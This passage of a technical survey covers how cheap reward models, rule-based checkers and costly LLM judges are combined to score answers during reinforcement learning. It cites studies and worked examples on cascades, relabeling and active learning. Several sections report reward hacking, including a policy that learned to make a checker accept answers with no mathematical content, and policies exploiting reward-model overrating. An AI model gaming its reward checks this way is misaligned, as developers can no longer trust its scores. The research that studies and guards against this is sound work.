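Qwen3-32B was also a questionable choice of judge, because an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model in the same study beat it on every preference benchmark, 97.6% to 86.8% on RewardBench and 76.4% to 61.5% on JudgeBench. A developer who already had that reward model would have had no reason to call this judge on such questions.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), an independent guide drafted with help from language models, draws practical advice from these failures. It recommends against a cascade if the cheap scorer is right less than 60% of the time, and warns that a cascade's potential is limited if the correlation between the two scorers' errors exceeds 80%. These cut-offs are rules of thumb, not measured limits. The guide also says the JEV cascade cuts costs by 70% to 80%, which fits the result on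 RewardBench, but the saving on harder questions was only a quarter.

### From fixed answers to a changing policy

None of these studies trained a policy on a cascade's verdicts, and a threshold that works on fixed answers may stop working as the policy learns. Jung and colleagues' guarantee assumes that new pairs resemble the labeled ones. They tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The cascade still met an 85% target in 91% of trials, although it gave verdicts on only 55% of pairs.

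That result is encouraging, but nobody had trained those chatbots to score well with these judges. A policy in training can keep earning rewards for the reward model's confident mistakes, because the router does not send those answers to the expensive judge.

On RM-Bench, JEV's verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong on 1.5% of pairs when the better answer was more elaborate, and on 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. A policy that learned to write elaborate but mistaken answers would produce more pairs of the second kind, which would raise the error rate among accepted verdicts even if the threshold stayed the same.

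The escalation rate is also hard to predict. In training, the reward model compares answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt. The JEV cascade escalated 68% of pairs on PPE, the benchmark here that most closely matches this setting. By contrast, Xu and colleagues' uncertainty measure escalated far fewer of the policy's pairs than of benchmark pairs. JEV's confidence falls when two answers are hard to tell apart, while Xu and colleagues' measure rises when a pair is unlike the training data. A policy's answers can be both similar to each other and similar to the training data.

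Developers could recheck the threshold during training by having the judge score a fresh sample of the policy's pairs. If they have no human labels, they can treat the judge's verdicts as correct and count every accepted verdict that differs from the judge's as a loss. Checking 100 pairs after every ten batches would have added about 700 judge calls to Xu and colleagues' run, or 0.6% of its 116,736 pairs. But under Li and colleagues' rule, a single disagreement in 100 pairs gives a lower bound of −2.6 points, which fails the two-point limit. Developers would therefore need larger samples or a looser limit to avoid sending nearly every pair to the judge.

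## Should the judge see the highest-scoring or the disputed samples instead?

Instead of relying on the reward model's uncertainty, a router can send the judge the highest-scoring answers, the answers that the reward model tends to get wrong in one direction, or the answers on which several cheap reward models disagree.

### Why mistakes about the best answers do the most damage

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among high-scoring answers. The argument starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training finds the best policy under that penalty, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e<sup>r/β</sup>, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.2 and two answers start out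 equally likely, one with a reward of 1 ends up about 148 times as likely as one with a reward of 0.

To see what this does to errors, rank all the answers that the starting model could give from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with equal probability at every level. Suppose the reward model uses the same range of scores but puts some answers in the wrong order. The average true quality after training is then

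$$V = \frac{1}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du$$

where q(u) is the true quality of the answers that the reward model scores u. A mistake about answers with score u therefore has a weight of e<sup>u/β</sup>, which grows exponentially with the score.

With β at 0.2, a perfect reward model raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.81. If the reward model reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, average quality still reaches 0.79. If it reverses the order of the best half, average quality reaches only 0.63, so the same mistake lowers quality 12 times as much at the top. The training statistics would not reveal the difference, because the average reward and the distance from the starting model depend only on how the scores are distributed, which is the same in all three cases.

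Zhang and colleagues also calculated how much of the ranking has to be right. A reward model that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the best possible win rate once the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. One that ranked the top 40% correctly gave a nearly optimal result even if it ranked the rest wrongly. The calculation assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal scores, but real reward models also make errors that vary from answer to answer.

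Their experiments used rubrics instead of a reward model. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked every answer against it. The initial rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference on 40.3% of pairs in which both answers came from a strong model, compared with 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model (ties counted as errors). The rubrics were therefore less accurate on the stronger model's answers, where accuracy matters most according to the theory.

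GPT-4.1 improved the rubrics by comparing pairs of excellent answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. This raised accuracy by 7.6 points on the strong pairs and 3.6 points on the weak ones. A policy trained with the improved rubrics beat a fixed opponent on 39.7% of general prompts, up from 31.3% with the initial rubrics. In long runs on health and finance questions, over-optimization also began later. These results support using the judge on the top-scoring answers, but the study did not test a router.

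### When the top of the ranking is wrong

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examined a simpler use of reward models. In best-of-N selection, a fixed model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score, with no training. The average quality of the returned answer is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

where Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at position u in the reward model's ranking. The factor u<sup>N−1</sup> is tiny except near the top. With 16 answers, the winner has an even chance of coming from the top 4% of the ranking, and with 64 answers, from the top 1%.

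Gui and colleagues prove that writing more answers can make the result worse only if Q turns downward somewhere. Whether it does depends on the reward model's largest errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, writing more answers always helps. If very large errors are common enough, a high enough score no longer indicates quality, and the highest-scoring answer is no better than a random one. It can be worse than random if the reward model makes its largest errors on bad answers.

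Such failures were rare in a test of 13 reward models on five tasks from PPE, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of the ranking was better than average. All six exceptions involved writing code. In the worst of them, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than a random one.

The quality of the top eighth, measured on labeled data, predicted where a limit on N would help, with an AUROC of 0.98. Ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97, a difference within the margin of error. A developer who already knows that a reward model ranks poorly on a task therefore has most of the information needed to predict that a limit would help there. These tests involved no router either, but they suggest that judging the top answers would help much more on some tasks than on others.

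### Sixteen answers and four judge calls

The best use of a few judge calls can depend on whether the scores are used for best-of-N selection or for a policy update. Best-of-N selection discards low-ranked answers, so their scores hardly matter, but in a policy update every score affects the advantages.

Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The judge can grade four of them on the same scale. If it graded them all, it would lower answer 1 from 10 to 6 and answer 6 from 6 to 3, raise answer 9 from 5 to 8 and answer 13 from 3 to 7, and leave the other scores unchanged. The reward model is most uncertain about answers 6, 9, 13 and 16, and is confident about answer 1. The table shows the RLOO advantages when the judge grades the four highest-scoring answers and when it grades the four most uncertain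 ones.

| | Judge grades all 16 | Reward model only | Judge grades the top four | Judge grades the four most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality of the top-ranked answer | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Advantage of answer 1 | 1.07 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 5.07 |
| Advantage of answer 6 | −2.13 | 1.07 | 1.33 | −2.40 |
| Advantage of answer 9 | 3.20 | 0 | 0.27 | 2.93 |
| Advantage of answer 13 | 2.13 | −2.13 | −1.87 | 1.87 |
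| Sum of squared errors in all 16 advantages | 0 | 57 | 38 | 17 |

Grading the top four answers finds the best one, while grading the four most uncertain leaves the overrated answer 1 in first place. But grading the uncertain four is better for the policy update. Grading the top four leaves answer 6 with a positive advantage and answer 13 with a negative one, so the update pushes both in the wrong direction. Grading the uncertain four corrects both signs and leaves less than half as much squared error.

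This result depends on where the invented errors lie, and it covers only one update. In a single update, an error of a given size does the same damage anywhere in the ranking. The exponential weight in *Chasing the Tail* builds up over many updates. If the reward model keeps overrating answers like answer 1, they make up a growing share of each group the policy writes. Underrated answers like answer 13 become rarer, so later batches give fewer chances to correct the mistake.

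A router could send the judge some of the highest-scoring answers and some of the disputed ones. If the judge graded answers 1, 2, 9 and 13, the system would find the best answer and the squared error would fall to about 10. Grading only some of the answers in a group also mixes the judge's scores with the reward model's in one average, which causes other problems.

### Checking only the rejected answers

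Sometimes developers know in advance which way a cheap scorer errs. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three programs that check mathematics answers against known solutions. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because the policy wrote the solution in another form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours".

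Because nearly all of these errors are rejections of right answers, rechecking accepted answers helps very little. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore sends only the rejected answers to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which reads the problem, the known solution and the policy's answer and replies "True" or "False". This model was trained on 159,000 examples labeled by larger models. When two large models rechecked 226,000 answers that a rule-based program had rejected, they agreed that 38.5% were right. This is a share of rejected answers, so it is not comparable with the 14% of right answers that Huang and colleagues' programs missed.

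Wrong rejections are especially harmful when they affect a whole group. If the program gives every answer to a problem a 0, all the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from it. Early in one training run, the program marked no answer correct for about 50% of problems, compared with about 35% for a large language model.

Xu, Li and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO on 5,000 problems known to cause wrong rejections. HardVerify-Math is their own collection of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check by rule.

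| Starting model and scorer | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules then TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules then TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

TinyV added 6% to the cost of training and raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Most of that gain came from HardVerify-Math. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. A rule-based program marked the final answers on those three tests, so their scores may understate the improvement.

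Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used a small reasoning model as the second checker. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0% with rules alone to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer because the second checker wrote out its reasoning. The gain was larger, at 3.6 points, on general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of right answers.

### How a policy can exploit the second checker

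A checker that sees only rejected answers can change a 0 to a 1 but never a 1 to a 0. Each time it wrongly changes a score, the policy gets a reward it did not earn, and training can make such mistakes more common. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their second checker, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, where it recognized 62% of the right answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%.

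The policy trained with this better checker reached only 55.6%, barely above the result with rules alone. After about 450 training steps, the checker's rewards rose sharply, but GPT-4o's scores on a sample of the same answers did not. The policy had learned to get the checker to accept answers with no mathematical content, and its accuracy then collapsed. The checker without fine-tuning did not fail in this way during training, but Huang and colleagues could also fool it easily with deliberately meaningless answers. They suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this flaw.

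Checkers that gave a verdict without writing any reasoning were much harder to fool. In another training run with one of these, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. TinyV also replies with only a label, so it may be similarly hard to fool.

Rule-first checking works because nearly all the answers the rules accept are correct and need no further check. A reward model overrates some answers and underrates others, so neither its high scores nor its low scores can be trusted without checking. Applying the same design to open-ended answers would leave the overrated ones unchecked, and those errors drive over-optimization.

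### One proof check for a whole group

When several answers reach the same result, the judge can assess them all at once. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this to train on mathematics problems without known solutions. The policy writes eight answers to a problem, and the system takes the most common final result. It then translates the problem and that result into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and searches for a proof. If a proof passes the check, every answer with that result gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A batch of 128 problems contains 1,024 answers but needs only 128 proof checks.

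Checking the most common result makes sense because one successful check rewards the largest number of answers. But the majority can be wrong, and the search for a proof can fail even when the result is right. Chen and colleagues tested several ways to assign rewards when no proof is found. For their largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding the majority anyway gave an average score of 34.2% on nine benchmarks and 0% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Giving no reward gave an average of 43.2%.

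Their own method, ResZero, gave 43.9%. It slightly penalizes the majority answer and rewards the other answers according to how much they agree with each other. Suppose five answers share an unproved result, two share another, and the last has a result of its own. The rewards are about −0.002 for each of the five, 0.108 for each of the two and −0.204 for the last. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each of the two has an advantage of about 1.2. If the majority's result had been proved, each of the five would have had an advantage of 0.77. Training with ResZero can therefore push the policy harder toward an unproved minority result than a proof would push it toward the majority result. Chen and colleagues found that ResZero beat giving no reward by an average of 1.3 points across three models, but most of the benefit for the largest model came from not rewarding the unproved majority.

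Overall, JURY-RL did about as well as training with known solutions and better than training with a judge.

| Source of rewards | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known solutions | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| Judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| Majority vote, no check | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |

The proof check was not fully reliable, because the translation into Lean can be wrong. On the training problems, 84.5% of the results it accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for the judge. The judge accepted more of the right results, 96.1% compared with 88.0%. As in rule-first checking, accepting fewer wrong results seems to have mattered more than accepting more of the right ones.

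The method works only if a program can group the samples by their final results. Eight essays on the same subject have no most common result, so the judge would have to read each one.

### Concentrating comparisons on the leaders

A judge that compares answers in pairs can also save calls by concentrating on the leading ones. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, do this with a pivot tournament, which selects the best of N candidates as follows:

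1. The system arranges the candidates in a random ring, and the judge compares each one with its two neighbors. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, which balances any preference for a position.
2. The k candidates with the best results become the pivots.
3. The judge compares every other candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with each other.
4. The candidate with the highest average result wins.

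For 20 candidates and three pivots, this takes at most 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 190. After the first round, the judge never compares two weak candidates, because the outcome would not affect the choice.

Kwok and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing computer commands. They collected 20 attempts at each task and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The table adds the share of the full tournament's gain over a random choice.

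| Method | Comparisons | Tasks solved | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random attempt | 0 | 52.6% | 0 |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% | 0.89 |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% | 0.92 |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% | 0.98 |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% | 1 |

Three pivots kept 92% of the gain with 36% of the comparisons, and one pivot kept 89% with 20%. The same judge ran both rounds, so this was not a cascade. A developer could save more judge calls by using a reward model for the first round, but the reward model could then leave a good answer out of the pivots. The judge would still compare that answer with each pivot in the next round.

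Kwok and colleagues also used the tournament in training. When they added its scores to the usual rewards for correct answers, Qwen3-8B reached the same accuracy on MATH in about 10% fewer GRPO steps. This required a score for every answer, not just the best one. Low-ranked answers are compared less often, so their scores are noisier, but all of them are compared with the same pivots, so their results are comparable.

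### Sending disputed samples to the judge

Another option is to score each sample with several reward models and send the judge the samples on which they disagree. If two models rank a pair differently, one of them must be wrong, but this method misses any mistake that all the models share.

Suppose five reward models compare 1,000 pairs of answers. They agree on 700 pairs, but all five are wrong on 60 of those. The other 300 pairs go to a judge that is right 90% of the time. The system is then right on 640 + 270 = 910 pairs. Even a perfect judge would only raise that to 940, because the judge never sees the 60 pairs that all five reward models get wrong.

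Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because the policy may learn to write more of the answers that every reward model overrates. The escalation rate might then fall, and a developer could mistake the drop for an improvement in the reward models.

### When agreement misleads

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied a case where most of the harm comes from confident agreement on wrong answers. They trained policies on mathematics problems, treating a policy's most common answer to each problem as correct. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, because wrong majority answers earned rewards and became more common. The researchers then let the system obtain the true solution for 20% of the problems and asked which problems it should choose. They call this setting Reinforcement Learning with Active Verifiable Rewards (RLAVR).

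Their selection rule measures how much the true solution would change the policy update. If A is the list of advantages calculated with the true solution and Ã is the list calculated with the majority's answer, the gap is

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \tilde A_i)^2}$$

Suppose six of eight answers agree on a wrong result and the other two are right. With GRPO, scoring the answers against the majority's result gives each one exactly the opposite advantage from scoring them against the true solution. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.66, the largest possible for eight answers. The distance is 0 if the majority is right. If none of the eight is right, it is 2.83, because scoring against the true solution gives every answer an advantage of 0.

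A router that selects for disagreement would instead pick a group where two answers share a wrong result and the other six are all different. If one of those six is right, the gap is 4.41, so correcting this group would change the update less than correcting the confident majority.

The gap cannot be calculated without the true solution, so Wang and colleagues predict it with two small classifiers. Their method, CARE, works in three steps:

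1. The first classifier estimates the probability that the majority is right, using the policy's internal state, the lengths of the answers and how they are distributed. The system keeps the majority's answer for the problems with the highest estimates, but gives them less weight when the probability is lower.
2. For the remaining problems, the second classifier predicts how many of the minority answers are right, which determines the expected gap. The system obtains true solutions for the problems with the largest expected gaps.
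3. The system drops the other problems from the update and uses the new solutions to retrain both classifiers.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3. The methods in all but the first and last rows used true solutions for 20% of the problems.

| Choice of problems | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true solutions | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
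| Most disagreement among the answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Largest true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True solutions for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Choosing by disagreement did no better than random choice on the two smaller models and only 1.4 points better on the largest. CARE beat both on all three models. It recovered 55% to 88% of the improvement from having every true solution, and in a separate test on the smallest model, it matched full supervision with 40% of the solutions.

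Better selection explains only part of this result. The method in the fourth row chose problems using the true gap, which no practical method could do, yet CARE did better with predictions. This is probably because the other methods kept the majority's answer for every problem without a true solution, while CARE dropped the doubtful ones. When Wang and colleagues trained the other methods only on problems with true solutions, those methods improved too. Dropping a doubtful sample requires no judge call, so a developer should consider it before paying for one.

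The experiments used true solutions, which are more reliable than a judge's verdicts would be. But the gap could be defined similarly for a cascade, as the difference between the advantages from the reward model and those from the judge. Jitkrittum and colleagues recommend predicting how much more accurate the second model would be. For reinforcement learning, it may be better to predict how much the judge's verdicts would change the update, since a correction that barely alters the advantages is not worth a call to the judge. Choosing whole groups, as CARE does, also avoids mixing two kinds of score within a group.

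CARE has a weakness that such a router would share. During training, it obtains solutions only for problems where the first classifier marks the majority answer as unreliable. If the classifier accepts a wrong majority answer, the system never obtains the true solution that would correct the error. Randomly checking a few accepted groups, as SSV does, would expose such mistakes with a few extra judge calls.

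## What does periodic relabeling with the judge add?

A cascade corrects individual scores but leaves the reward model unchanged, so the same mistake can recur in the next batch. Periodic relabeling uses the judge's verdicts to retrain the reward model instead:

1. The judge labels an initial set of answers, and developers train a reward model on those labels.
2. The policy trains for K updates on the reward model's scores alone.
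3. The current policy writes fresh answers, and the judge labels them.
4. Developers retrain the reward model with the new labels.
5. Policy training resumes with the retrained reward model, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

### What the labels cost

Suppose a run has 1,000 updates of 1,024 samples each. Judging every sample would take 1,024,000 calls. If the judge instead labels 2,048 samples every 50 updates, it does so 20 times and needs 40,960 calls, or 4% as many. In general,

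share of judge calls = labels per refresh ÷ (updates between refreshes × samples per update)

At 10 seconds a call, 40,960 calls take 4.7 days of judge time, compared with 119 days for judging everything. The reward model also has to score every sample, which adds 1.2 days at 0.1 seconds each. An initial set of 10,000 labels would add about 1% of the calls needed to judge everything. Developers know the judge time in advance, whereas in a cascade it depends on how many samples the router escalates as the policy changes.

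A cascade could use the same 40,960 calls. Suppose its router finds samples on which the reward model is wrong 40% of the time and the judge 10% of the time. Escalating 40,960 of them corrects a net 12,288 verdicts, which raises average accuracy over the whole run by 1.2 percentage points. Relabeling is the better use of the calls if retraining improves the reward model's accuracy by more than 1.2 points on average. That is a modest gain, but it requires a reward model large enough to learn to match the judge's verdicts.

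### Why a frozen reward model goes stale

A flaw in a reward model can have little effect at first and later dominate its scores. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers contain an invented citation, and the reward model overrates these answers by one point because it saw so few of them in training. This error barely lowers the reward model's accuracy on a test set of the starting policy's answers.

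Training then makes overrated answers more common. With the drift penalty β at 0.2, as in the earlier example, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by 148. If rewards are otherwise equal, answers with invented citations grow from 1% to 60% of the total. The reward model has not changed, but its flaw now affects most of the answers it scores.

Relabeling works because the flaw becomes more common in the policy's answers as training exploits it, so the judge is more likely to receive examples of it. A sample of 2,048 answers would include about 20 with invented citations if drawn from the starting policy, and about 1,230 if drawn from the trained policy. The judge scores these answers even if the reward model is confident about them, so relabeling can catch errors that an uncertainty router misses. It cannot help if the judge also fails to detect invented citations. Until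 the next refresh, the policy also continues to train on inflated rewards.

### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied how over-optimization changes when developers repeat this loop. They trace the usual version, which relies on human labels, to Bai and colleagues (2022), who wanted to address a shortage of training data among high-scoring answers.

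The experiments used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators. It labeled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions in each round and also measured the true quality of the policies. The reward models being trained had only 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the policy trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak penalty for drifting from its starting point, which did little to prevent over-optimization.

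Wolf and colleagues measured that drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give to the trained policy's answers. In the first round, the annotator's scores collapsed and turned negative once the divergence passed about 200. In the comparison of ways to combine the labels, the scores stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergence. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the annotator's with each round. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

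Wolf and colleagues saw part of the problem only when they compared the whole distribution of scores rather than the averages. The reward model and the annotator diverged again late in every round, as the policy moved far from the answers that the annotator had labeled, so retraining only postpones staleness.

### Keeping old labels and restarting the policy

Developers have to decide what to do with the labels from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues tried using only the newest labels, drawing a fixed number from all rounds, and pooling all the labels. Pooling worked best, and its advantage was already visible in the second round. At 70 million parameters, averaging the weights or the scores of successive reward models did not match pooling. At 160 million, averaging the scores or using the lowest score came close by the fourth round.

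Pooling makes each retraining longer than the last. In the invented run with 20 refreshes, the last refresh uses 40,960 labels, and one pass through the data at every refresh totals about 430,000 training examples. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring one, so retraining would take more computation than scoring all 1,024,000 samples once with the reward model. That is much less than the judge would use, but too much to ignore.

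The policy's starting point in each round mattered even more. Restarting from the original model each time was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round did not recover once they had over-optimized in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that started partway between the previous round's initial and final weights improved steadily, but the worst runs still did not recover.

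This is a problem for the loop described above, in which the policy continues training after each refresh. Restarting at each of the 20 refreshes and repeating all the training up to that point would take 10,500 updates instead of 1,000. But the policies in this study trained for 6,000 steps between refreshes and had often over-optimized by the next one. More frequent refreshes might correct the reward model before the policy over-optimizes and has to be restarted, though the experiment did not test this.

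The simulated annotator also makes the task easier than a real judge would. It is itself a one-pass reward model, so its labels may be easier for a smaller model of the same type to imitate than verdicts based on written reasoning. Because it also supplies the final scores, its errors cannot be detected from the results.

### A refreshed reward model for robot videos

*ROBOALIGN-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the loop with an actual judge. Its policy generates video instead of text, predicting the frames that should follow from a camera image and a robot's planned actions. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads the instruction and eight frames of the video, writes out its reasoning, and grades six qualities, such as whether the robot completes the task and whether objects obey the laws of physics. The grades add up to a maximum of 10.

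Wu and colleagues trained the judge on 10,000 annotated videos. On 50 videos that people had graded, its total scores correlated at 0.89 with the human totals. They then distilled the judge into a reward model with 98 million parameters, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with the judge's. The reward model takes about 20 milliseconds per video and the judge about 2.8 seconds, a 140-fold difference.

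Every K policy updates, the judge scores fresh videos from the current policy, and the reward model trains on those scores. The published comparison separates the effect of these refreshes from that of distillation:

| Reward model | Total score from the judge (maximum 10) | Task completion (maximum 2) | Visual error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled once | 8.09 | 1.58 | 0.176 |
| Refreshed during training | 8.52 | 1.72 | 0.173 |

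The strongest competing video model scored 7.74, so more than half of the finished system's lead depended on the refreshes. But the judge whose labels trained the reward model also gave the scores in the first two columns, and a policy can learn to get high scores from a particular judge. The visual error compares the video with what really happened and does not involve the judge. It fell by 0.003, far less than its standard deviation of about 0.013.

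Human raters preferred the finished system to the strongest competitor in 66.7% of comparisons, with 10% ties. This result supports the system as a whole but does not show how much the refreshes contributed. The refreshed reward model also learned from more judge labels, so some of its advantage may come from the number of labels rather than their freshness. Wu and colleagues did not train a policy directly on the judge's rewards because they considered the judge too slow, so a recovered fraction cannot be calculated.

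Periodic relabeling can easily take longer than scoring with the reward model. For 1,000 updates with 16 videos each, the published estimate is 320 seconds for the reward model's scoring alone, compared with about 45,000 seconds if the judge scored the videos one at a time. If the judge labeled 160 videos every 100 updates, that would add 4,480 seconds, 14 times the reward model's scoring time. The total would still be about 11% of the time the judge would need to score every video.

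### Labeling while training continues

A refresh doesn't have to interrupt the policy's training. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes ONI, an early system whose judge runs in the background. The policy is an agent that plays NetHack, a dungeon game in which useful rewards are rare. As it plays, the game produces short text messages, and the judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters, labels each one by whether it suggests progress.

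ONI's agent normally takes about 32,000 game steps per second. It took 30,000, or 94% of its normal speed, with the judge labeling messages in the background on a separate machine, and 26,000, or 81%, when the system also trained a reward model on the labels. In a run of 2 billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, the judge labeled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of what the agent saw.

Because labels are so scarce, ONI sends the newest messages to the judge first, which keeps the labels close to the agent's current behavior. It also waits for 25,000 labels before training the reward model continuously, because a model trained heavily on a small early set could overfit.

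Zheng and colleagues describe three ways to turn the labels into rewards:

| Method | What the judge does | How the agent gets its reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Marks a message helpful or unhelpful | The system looks up the exact message and gives no reward if it has no label | Cannot score new messages |
| Classification | Marks a message helpful or unhelpful | A trained model predicts the label | Gives a small success the same reward as a large one |
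| Ranking | Chooses the better of two messages, or a tie | A Bradley-Terry model gives a graded score | The scale changes as the model learns |

For the ranking method, ONI normalizes new scores using a running average and standard deviation. The lookup method needs no trained model and suits a game that often repeats its messages, but it would be nearly useless for a chatbot, which rarely writes the same long answer twice.

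ONI matched Motif, an earlier system that needed an existing set of game observations and finished all its labeling before the agent began to train. This is good evidence that labeling during training can replace a separate labeling stage, at least in this game.

For a language model, the benefit of labeling in the background depends on how many judge calls can run at once. Labeling 2,048 answers at 10 seconds each takes 5.7 hours one at a time, but less than two minutes with 200 calls in parallel. With enough parallel calls, a developer can pause the policy's training during labeling instead of continuing with an outdated reward model.

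### Which answers the judge should label

The simplest way to choose what the judge labels is to sample the current policy's answers at random. Active learning is meant to improve on this by selecting the pairs whose labels should help the reward model most, but theoretical and experimental results differ on which kinds of pairs those are.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for pairs that are nearly tied. Their goal is a reward model that ranks every pair in a fixed collection correctly. They start from the estimated gap between two answers and a margin of error around it. If the whole range is on one side of zero, the model already knows which answer is better, and another label would add little. Their rule chooses the pair with the largest value of

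margin of error − size of the estimated gap

The table applies the rule to three answers with estimated scores of 3 ± 1 for A, 1 ± 0.5 for B and 1.5 ± 2 for C. For simplicity, it adds the two margins of error in each pair.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible range | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| A over C | 1.5 | −1.5 to 4.5 | 1.5 |
| C over B | 0.5 | −2 to 3 | 2 |

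The rule chooses C and B. A and C have a wider range, but there is less uncertainty about which of them is better. Zhao and Jun also work through a case in which the reward model has to learn ten separate quantities, one equal to 0.1 and the others equal to 1. A method that uses only the margin of error needs on the order of 1,000 labels, while theirs needs about 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

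Experiments in *ActiveUltraFeedback* support nearly the opposite conclusion. For each prompt, 30 language models write an answer, a reward model estimates each answer's score and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picks two answers for the judge to label. The new labels are used to update the reward model before the next batch of prompts. Two of the rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, are designed to pick answers that differ greatly in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, which is A and C in the example above. DRTS draws random values from the estimated score distributions and picks one answer with a high draw and one with a low draw.

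The table shows the improvement, in percentage points, of a policy and a separate reward model trained on each resulting dataset. The policy column averages four tests, and the reward models were tested on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench.

| Rule for choosing a pair | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four random answers, and one of the others | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
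| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large and a small Qwen model, no judge | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best answer and a close rival | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

DeltaUCB produced the best reward model with only 2 of the 30 answers per prompt judged. Choosing the most uncertain comparison produced a reward model only 1.9 points better than random selection, just under the study's 2-point threshold for a significant difference. Uncertainty may therefore be a poor way to choose training data, even if it is a good reason to correct a single score with the judge.

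A label on a near tie is also less reliable. If the true gap is 0.2, a Bradley-Terry annotator chooses the better answer only 55% of the time. Zhao and Jun allow for this by collecting more labels, but the same judge may repeat its mistake when asked again. Near ties also matter less for reinforcement learning, because swapping the scores of two almost equal answers barely changes their RLOO advantages. Zhao and Jun leave open how reward-model accuracy affects the trained policy.

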